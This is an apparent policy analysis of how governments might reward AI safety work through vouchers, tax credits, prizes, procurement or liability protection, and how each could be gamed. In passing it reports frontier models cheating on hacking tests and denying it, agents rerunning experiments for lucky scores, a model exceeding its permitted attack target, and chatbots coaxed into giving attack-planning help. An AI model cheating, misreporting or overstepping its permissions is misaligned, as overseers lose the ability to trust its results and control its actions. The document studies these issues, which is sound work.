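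SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, has carried out the kind of evaluation that a government could reward. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided access to the model on October 26, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. An official could check each of these steps without judging how original the work was.

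SecureBio's evaluation was also useful. An early version of the model, tested without the separate filters that normally screen biological requests, rarely refused to help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. If a reward had depended on a clean result, OpenAI would have had less reason to let outsiders test the model without its filters. Pediatric exclusivity avoids this problem by rewarding completed studies whatever their results.

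It is less clear whether an evaluation should count if the model cheats. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Because a model, unlike a drug, can cheat in its own trial, a protocol for AI would have to require testers to read the records of each run and say when a run is invalid. Otherwise, a developer could earn a reward for an evaluation that measured very little.

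Developers could also train a model on the test questions. For this reason, the testing company Gray Swan keeps private the questions used in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. A government could likewise keep its questions secret while publishing its method so that developers know what to prepare for.

### A measured reduction in harm

Rewarding better results would come closest to what the public wants. Chen and colleagues show that researchers can measure improvement on some well-specified problems. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to do something harmful). For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, training it for about 30 minutes per attempt.

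On each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

Gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model answers truthfully 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 percent. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one test hidden from the agents. The leading method improved the hidden score for all ten failures, and the chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

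The hidden test matters because training against a single test did not improve results on others. If the government tied a reward to one published benchmark, developers would therefore probably raise their scores without making their models safer.

OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and reported the result, a government would want somebody else to repeat the comparison with new tasks before rewarding the apparent improvement.

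A developer can game a measured reduction by repeating the test until chance produces a good score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier result. If a score varies randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best of 20 identical attempts will on average look five to six points better than the method really is. The certifier should run the final test itself, once, on questions the developer has not seen.

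A developer could also game a safety test by making its model refuse almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that measures both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and how well they answer harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

Rare harms are much harder to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make that many runs impractical. Testers also can't measure a failure that nobody has thought of. Rewards for measured reductions therefore work best for frequent failures, which customers often notice and developers already have commercial reasons to fix. They are hardest to apply to rare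 disasters, where those commercial reasons are weakest.

### When ordinary progress looks like safety

A better score on a safety test may only mean that the model has become more capable. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers present such progress as safety work. To find out which tests allow it, they gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the first principal component of the results, the weighted combination that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.

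They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
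| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
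| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The first four tests in the table are therefore at least as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary capability test. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any extra safety research.

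Developers have already reported such scores as safety results. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind used BBQ Disambiguated, a version of the bias test in which the facts are clear, as a safety metric. Scores on this version have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, and BBQ's creators had included it only as a comparison for the ambiguous version.

These correlations come from models that are more than two years old, and newer models may rank differently. A low correlation also doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that measures nothing meaningful would have one too. A test that tracks capability across different models can still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same model.

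A government could subtract the improvement it would expect from capability alone from a model's gain on a safety test. Suppose each extra point of capability comes with four extra points on the safety test across existing models. If a new model gains three points of capability and 15 points on the safety test, the government would expect 12 of those 15 and reward only the other three. The 12 expected points may also reflect a safer model, but the developer would have gained them anyway by building a more capable model to sell.

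The same adjustment would reward a developer for preventing a decline in safety scores. If a model's score on a sycophancy test usually falls two points for each point of capability it gains, a model that gains three points of capability without becoming more sycophantic has scored six points better than expected. The certifier would have to run the capability tests itself, because a developer could make its safety gains look larger by making its model underperform on those tests.

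### How well experts and models judge safety research

Much safety research has no measurable score to improve. For example, a paper on how to detect deception in future models may be valuable long before anyone can test its method on those models. Officials would have to rely on expert judgment to reward such work.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much experts agree about which research is worth doing. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more often than by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments that a researcher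 made with strong confidence.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, narrowly above chance. None of the other models did clearly better than chance, not even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

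Experts in a real reward program would probably agree less than 77 percent of the time, because Baig and colleagues removed the close calls, and most disputes over a reward would be about close calls. If a company expected reviewers to agree about as often as they would by chance, it would heavily discount the reward, as it would a voucher that officials award at their discretion. Finished research may be easier to judge than proposals because it has results, but even experts who agree can be wrong.

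AI reviewers would also be open to manipulation. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. A developer could exploit this by writing its application to echo the government's announcement. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

An AI reviewer's verdict can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize flawed research proposals, an older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, accepted all the sound proposals but caught only about 5 percent of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56 percent of the unsound ones but accepted only 74 percent of the sound ones.

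AI models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. Chen and colleagues' agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, taking about six hours on average. The comparison was unequal, because the 28 researchers had one attempt each, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the experiment shows that outsiders can verify progress on a well-specified failure without having to agree on which idea was most promising.

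Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research on less measurable questions could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A large reward would increase this danger, since it would go to whoever produced the most convincing results. A government would do better to offer exclusivity for completed evaluations and for reductions in well-specified failures, and to fund open-ended research with grants.

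### Who would certify the work

AISI already does much of what a certifier would have to do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on a simulated company network that AISI built with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. A certifier would need access to models without safeguards as well as to the versions customers use.

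A government body would struggle to test every application fast enough to keep up with the industry, especially on a budget like its US counterpart's $15 million. Private testers could do more of the work, but a tester that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient. The government could license the testers, assign them to developers and pay them, but it would still have to decide what work to pay them for.

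Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model auditors who choose whether to be diligent or lax in looking for unsafe conduct by AI companies. Being diligent costs an auditor one unit, and being lax costs nothing. In their main example, a diligent auditor has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company and a lax one never does. Companies see whether their auditor is diligent before deciding how careful to be.

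An obvious policy is to pay a bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. The alternative that Bova and colleagues propose, "vigilant incentives", pays every auditor but takes the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give the following profits for the auditor:

| How companies behave | Bounty, diligent | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, diligent | Vigilant, lax |
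|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching unsafe companies doesn't keep an auditor diligent if companies behave safely whenever they face a diligent auditor. The diligent auditor then catches nobody and earns no bounty, but still pays for equipment and staff. It therefore becomes lax, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a diligent auditor would still have nobody to catch.

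With vigilant incentives, a diligent auditor keeps its payment when companies behave safely, while a lax one loses it. The payment has to be larger than the extra cost of diligence, but not so large that auditors hold up development when the risks are small. Auditors can still grow complacent, because a lax auditor earns more than a diligent one if companies are safe whatever the auditor does. Unsafe conduct can then return once auditors stop looking.

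The government also has to discover what auditors miss. When companies adjust their behavior to the auditor, any payment above one unit makes diligence worthwhile if the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a quarter of them, a lax auditor keeps three quarters of its payments on average, so the payment has to be more than four units. Even with private auditors, then, the government would still need a capable public tester to repeat a sample of their work.

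The government could pay auditors a fixed fee for each reward application they check, and take the fee back if a repeat test showed that they had passed work that should have failed. Auditors in the model never reject work that should pass, but real ones might reject doubtful applications to protect their fees. The government should therefore recheck some rejections too, and take back the fee for any that were wrong.

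### How developers might game the reward

Each of the main ways in which drug companies have earned rewards cheaply has a likely counterpart in AI.

| In medicine | In AI | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A voucher for an old drug, such as miltefosine | A method the developer already uses, submitted as new | Registration before the work begins |
| A common disease split into rare subgroups | One improvement submitted as several | One score for a fixed list of failures |
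| Cheap pediatric studies of best-selling drugs | Cheap tests of the most profitable model | Officials choose the model and the test |
| An approved drug that patients can't get | A certified method that the developer doesn't use | Delayed rewards and unannounced checks |

Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method in a short paper before training began, and the system froze the paper before anyone saw the results. A government could require the same of developers, which would exclude methods they had already published and stop them from changing their aims to fit the results. But a developer could finish a project in private and then register it as a plan. Registration also can't show whether the developer would have done the work without a reward.

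Developers could easily claim several rewards for one improvement because safety tests already come in narrow categories. Gray Swan reports separate results for chemical and biological misuse, where Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has failure rates of 5.7 and 6.2 percent. If one improved filter lowered both rates, a developer might claim two rewards for it. A single reward based on the geometric mean of results across a fixed list of categories would prevent this and discourage developers from working only on the easiest ones. However, work on a newly discovered danger would earn nothing until officials added it to the list, and developers could not plan around a list that changed often.

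Cheap tests of profitable models could produce even larger windfalls than pediatric exclusivity did. In the earlier example, releasing a leading model one month sooner was worth up to $174 million. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, not counting the chips used for training. If officials specify the tests, as the FDA does for pediatric studies, they can ask for much more than a few days of automated work.

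Officials could also direct the testing towards the weakest models, which may need it most. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed at a cost of under $300, so a sensible attacker would use one of those two. But early release would be worth little to a developer with few sales, however badly its model needed work, and choosing the right test would not change that.

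A developer might also stop using a safety method after earning the reward, particularly if the method slows the model down or drives away customers. Tests before release can't rule this out, so officials would need to check the public version without warning. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar check, in which testers from the US Government Accountability Office covertly questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots refused at first but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks.

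Covert testers can see whether a model refuses a request, but not whether the developer still monitors its own agents or uses a certified method to train its next model. Inspectors would need access to the developer's systems to check those practices. The government would also have to delay part of the reward until the inspectors finished, because it can't take back an early release once customers have the model.

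## Exclusivity compared with tax credits, prizes, purchasing and liability protection

A government that can verify safety work must still choose how to reward it. Exclusivity is worth using only if it encourages safety work better than the alternatives. Researchers and campaigners have proposed tax credits, cash payments, purchasing preferences and protection from lawsuits, mostly in more detail than anyone has proposed a voucher for AI safety.

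### Tax credits for safety research

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would give developers a tax credit for spending on safety research, modeled on the orphan drug tax credit. According to Narotzki, a professor at the University of Akron who reviewed an earlier draft, the qualifying costs would include alignment research, tests of how well a model resists attackers, and training staff in secure design. The government would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor could check and refine them later. Tax credits are also much easier to take back than exclusivity. A developer whose model caused a serious failure would have to repay its tax benefits, and the money would go to independent safety research.

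Frontier developers are not short of money, but Arbel argues that a tax credit could still influence which project a research director assigns the next team of engineers to. Arbel also thinks developers would be irrational to disguise capability research as safety work to get a modest subsidy. But relabeling a project costs much less than redirecting it, so a credit large enough to change what researchers do would also be large enough to make relabeling worthwhile.

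The advocacy group behind Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposed a 25 percent credit that would expire after ten years. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on safety research than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety plan. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that the group wanted Republicans in Congress to add the credit to that year's budget package. The formula is simple:

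Credit = 0.25 × qualifying spending, if spending is higher than last year

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million and earns a $10 million credit, but it also describes the $10 million as income on which the developer would pay no tax. A true credit would cut the developer's tax bill by $10 million, or 25 percent of its research spending. Exempting $10 million of income from the 21 percent corporate tax would save it only $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of that spending.

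Requiring spending to rise is meant to ensure that the credit supports research that would not have happened otherwise, but it works badly if the credit then covers all the spending, as in Haykel's example. A developer that raises its spending from $39 million to $40 million would receive $10 million for $1 million of extra research. A developer that planned to spend $40 million every year could instead alternate between $30 million and $50 million, and collect $12.5 million every other year for the same total spending. Crediting only the increase would fix most of this, but it would still reward a fast-growing company for safety spending that would have grown anyway.

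The proposal's eight research areas include privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration", so a developer might claim the tax credit for designing a better chat interface. A start-up without profits, or a nonprofit that pays no tax, would gain nothing from an ordinary credit. For developers operating at a loss, Haykel suggests a credit that the government pays out in cash or that they can sell. A tradable credit would resemble a voucher, but it should sell for close to its face value because any buyer with a large enough tax bill could use it.

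### Milestone payments and prizes

A cash reward can depend on results instead of spending. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse and Valet, 2024) proposes that the EU pay a preset sum to the first developer whose model reaches a safety milestone. Other developers could then compete for the next milestone. Testers would try to make each model misbehave, and the model would also have to perform well on ordinary tasks.

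The EU would have to choose a sum that attracts serious competitors without overpaying them. Rehse and Valet propose asking a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward they would accept and the most they would pay for AI chips. Each developer would have to buy chips at the price named by another developer that asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably be paired with one that had more expensive plans and valued chips more highly, so it would overpay for its chips.

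This works only if a developer that exaggerates would lose more on the chips than it could gain from a larger reward. If exaggerating would add €40 million to the reward and the developer has a one-in-four chance of winning, it gains €10 million on average. Exaggerating would be unprofitable only if it made the developer overpay for its chips by more than that. Rehse and Valet acknowledge that developers might also collude to push rewards up, which would be easiest in an industry with few competitors.

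Rehse and Valet's example of a milestone is factual accuracy, which customers already want. Paying only the first developer to finish also starts a race, which tempts developers to skimp on other precautions just as a race for exclusivity does. Rehse and Valet suggest that the EU could require winners to publish their models as open source. That would spread the safety techniques, but a leading developer would be unlikely to enter unless the reward exceeded what it could earn by keeping its model private.

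Delaney's *AI safety prizes* recommends prizes for safety problems where nobody can predict who will succeed but anyone can easily check a solution. Delaney's best candidate is equipment for verifying how data centers use their chips, such as a device that would let a data center run models but not train them. Engineers could specify what the device must do and how much it may cost.

Alignment is a poor fit because nobody can yet describe a solution precisely enough. AI control, which tries to limit the damage from a model that people can't trust, falls in between. A sponsor could set a target for how reliably a weak model must catch a stronger one's malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. Some interpretability problems also have solutions that can be checked. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tampered with a model and offered $50,000 to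 people who could find its hidden trigger.

Competitors for a prize have reason to keep partial results from one another, so several teams may waste money on the same dead end. Delaney suggests smaller interim prizes for entrants who publish what they learned. Some researchers also can't afford to work for years on the chance of winning. A sponsor could give them upfront grants, as foundations did for several drugs that earned priority review vouchers.

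Delaney thinks donors benefit from paying later because they can invest the money in the meantime. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that this helps only if the donor expects a higher return than the researcher does. If both expect to double their money in a year, a researcher would value a £2 million prize next year no more than £1 million today. The same discounting reduces the value of a voucher that arrives years after the work.

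Some prizes, such as the US government's Baldrige award for quality, carry no cash. Arbel cites an official estimate that the award's benefits exceed its costs by about 820 to 1. Arbel also notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition program have injury rates about half their industry's average. But careful employers are the most likely to join such a program, so the comparison doesn't show how many injuries the program prevents.

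### Government purchasing and credits for buyers

A government can reward safe developers by buying from them. Arbel's precedent is Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up the development of Covid vaccines. Suppose a government awards a $105 million contract to a developer with a safety certificate over a rival without one that bid $100 million. Taxpayers pay an extra $5 million, the developer earns the profit on the whole contract, and the government gets to use the safer model.

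The developer's reward depends on how much AI the government buys, and small companies find it hard to sell to governments. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) attributes this to long forms, short deadlines and rules written with established suppliers in mind. The British government has set aside up to £100 million for a simpler purchasing scheme. A nonprofit that studies companies' models may have nothing to sell even under the simplest rules.

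Arbel would also give private buyers a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for using certified models, as governments have done for energy-efficient appliances. Foreign developers would also have to meet the standard for their American customers to get the credit. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $14 billion in February 2026. If all the sales of a developer that size qualified, a 10 percent credit would cost taxpayers $1.4 billion a year, and most of that would go to customers who would have bought the same model anyway. Once every major model was certified, the credit would no longer give any of them an advantage over the others.

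### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers with legal protection. A government commission would license private organizations to write safety standards and certify developers that volunteered to meet them, with an audit every year. If a customer misused a certified developer's model to hurt somebody, the victim could not sue the developer for damages. The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing.

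Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier, so Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. That would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a license if doing so would expose several major companies to lawsuits over one company's failure.

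Ball compares AI to electricity and telephone networks, whose providers are largely immune from lawsuits over what their customers do. Courts are also an inefficient way to compensate people, since victims receive only about half of the money US courts award in injury lawsuits, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But Ball's plan has no equivalent fund. Someone who lost money to a hacker using a certified model could sue only the hacker, who might be impossible to find or unable to pay. Victims would therefore bear much of the cost of the developer's reward.

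Legal protection is also worth most to developers whose models are most open to misuse. Suppose two developers pass the same audit. One expects $50 million in misuse claims over the next year, and the other, whose model is better at hacking, expects $500 million. The second gets a reward ten times as large for the same safety work. Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then remain liable for disasters, which they otherwise have the least commercial reason to prevent.

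California considered a version of this idea in SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have given certified developers a defense against some civil claims, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. The governor signed the bill in September 2026. The final law sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, but neither StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) nor Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) mentions any protection from lawsuits in it. OpenAI supported the bill, while a software trade association warned that separate state standards would fragment regulation.

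StateScoop reports that Illinois now requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Rewarding a developer for an audit there would reward it for obeying the law, as pediatric exclusivity sometimes does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

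Some members of Congress want to increase AI developers' legal liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would help third parties bring claims against developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. If either effort succeeded, Ball's protection would become more valuable because it would exempt developers from more liability.

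### The rewards side by side

The table separates exclusivity that a developer must use on its own model from a voucher that it can sell.

| Reward | Who pays | Is the cost visible? | Does its size follow the value of the work? | Can small firms and nonprofits earn it? | Do the results become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity for the developer's own model | Its customers and rivals | Barely | No, it follows the model's sales | Only if they sell a model | Only if the law requires it |
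| Tradable voucher | The user's customers and rivals | Partly, through the sale price | No, it follows the voucher's price | Yes, by selling it | Only if the law requires it |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Yes, as lost revenue | No, it follows spending | Only if they can cash or sell it | Yes, under the 25 percent proposal |
| Milestone payment or prize | Taxpayers or donors | Yes | Yes, if the sponsor judges the value well | Yes, if they can finance the work | Only if the rules require it |
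| Purchasing preference | Taxpayers and losing bidders | Partly, through contract prices | No, it follows government demand | Rarely | Only if the contract requires it |
| Protection from lawsuits | Victims of misuse | No | No, it follows expected claims | Only if they risk being sued | Only if the certifier requires it |

A government could require publication as a condition of any of these rewards, so publication is no reason to prefer one over another. The size of the reward is a better basis for choosing, because only prizes and milestone payments let the sponsor offer more for more valuable work. The sponsor may misjudge that value, but it can at least try to match the reward to it, whereas the price of a voucher depends on what other companies hope to sell.

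Who receives the reward also matters when it makes a frontier developer more competitive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen (2023) finds in an economic model that subsidizing a developer often makes AI safer if that developer is much more concerned with safety than its rivals, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more concerned. Own-model exclusivity and purchasing preferences go to frontier developers, whereas a prize can go to an independent laboratory. Delaney suggests reserving some prizes for researchers outside the frontier companies, since cash motivates them more.

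### Paying $200 million for a safety result

Suppose a nonprofit develops a reliable way to stop models from helping with biological weapons and publishes it for all developers. The government wants to pay the nonprofit $200 million. This is a large sum for the field. The Alignment Project, an international grant program led by the UK's AI Security Institute, had a little over $36 million when it awarded its first grants to 60 projects, according to GovConExec.

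With a cash prize, taxpayers provide $200 million and the nonprofit receives all of it. Taxes also discourage some work and investment. If that costs the economy 30 cents per dollar raised, the total burden is $260 million.

Now suppose the government gives the nonprofit a voucher that keeps competing models off the market for a few months, and the nonprofit sells it to a frontier developer. With less competition, the developer's customers pay $250 million more, and rivals lose $150 million in profit. Cloud companies that resell the model keep $80 million of this $400 million, so the voucher is worth $320 million to the developer. The next-highest bidder would pay $200 million, so the nonprofit sells the voucher for about that price.

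The nonprofit receives half of the $400 million. The other half goes to the winning developer and the cloud companies, which did none of the safety work. Some customers also use an older model instead and lose benefits worth $50 million that no company collects, which brings the total burden to $450 million.

These numbers are invented, but in the drug industry, too, some of the money doesn't reach the developer the reward is meant for. In the earlier example of a best-selling drug with an extra year of exclusivity, the manufacturer kept $1.5 billion of about $2.5 billion in added sales. If it had bought the voucher for two-thirds of that $1.5 billion, the antibiotic developer would have received $1 billion, or 40 percent of the added sales.

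The waste is about the same in both versions of the AI example, $60 million from taxation in one and $50 million from the lost benefits in the other. The voucher costs its payers more mainly because another $200 million goes to companies other than the nonprofit. The nonprofit also bears more risk, because the price of its voucher would fall if the government awarded several others that year.

A voucher for faster review would be better for customers, who would get a new model sooner. But in the earlier estimate, a month's head start was worth at most $174 million to a leading developer, so one voucher could not raise $200 million. The voucher would also work only if there were a mandatory review with a queue, and US developers face no such review.

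### Payment without a budget

A legislature that refuses to spend money on AI safety could still create a voucher. Tsoy finds that subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. A voucher's payment comes from the market, and only after the work has succeeded. The researcher can also give the method away and still be paid, because the exclusivity applies to a different product.

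Other rewards can offer most of these advantages. Prizes and milestone payments also go only to successful work, and a sponsor can require the winner to publish. The government could set aside the prize money at the start so researchers would not depend on a new vote each year. It could also offer a fixed tax credit for a certified result and pay it in cash to researchers who owe no tax. Like existing tax credits, this credit would not need an annual appropriation. The voucher's remaining advantage over such a credit is that the voucher's cost does not appear in the budget.

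An exclusivity program is easier to pass because it needs no appropriation, but people who use AI still pay for it. Governments use AI too, so they would bear part of the cost through higher software prices. Legislators would have to vote for more money to enlarge a prize fund, whereas they could expand a voucher program without doing so, as Congress did when it added rare pediatric diseases.

A hidden payment can still be better than no payment. In the example, a safety result that prevented $1 billion of harm would justify the $450 million burden if nobody would have produced it without the voucher. The case for paying is much weaker if most of the rewarded work would have happened anyway. If only one result in seven depended on the reward, as in the most pessimistic count for tropical disease vouchers, each additional result would cost about $3.2 billion through vouchers and $1.8 billion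 through prizes.
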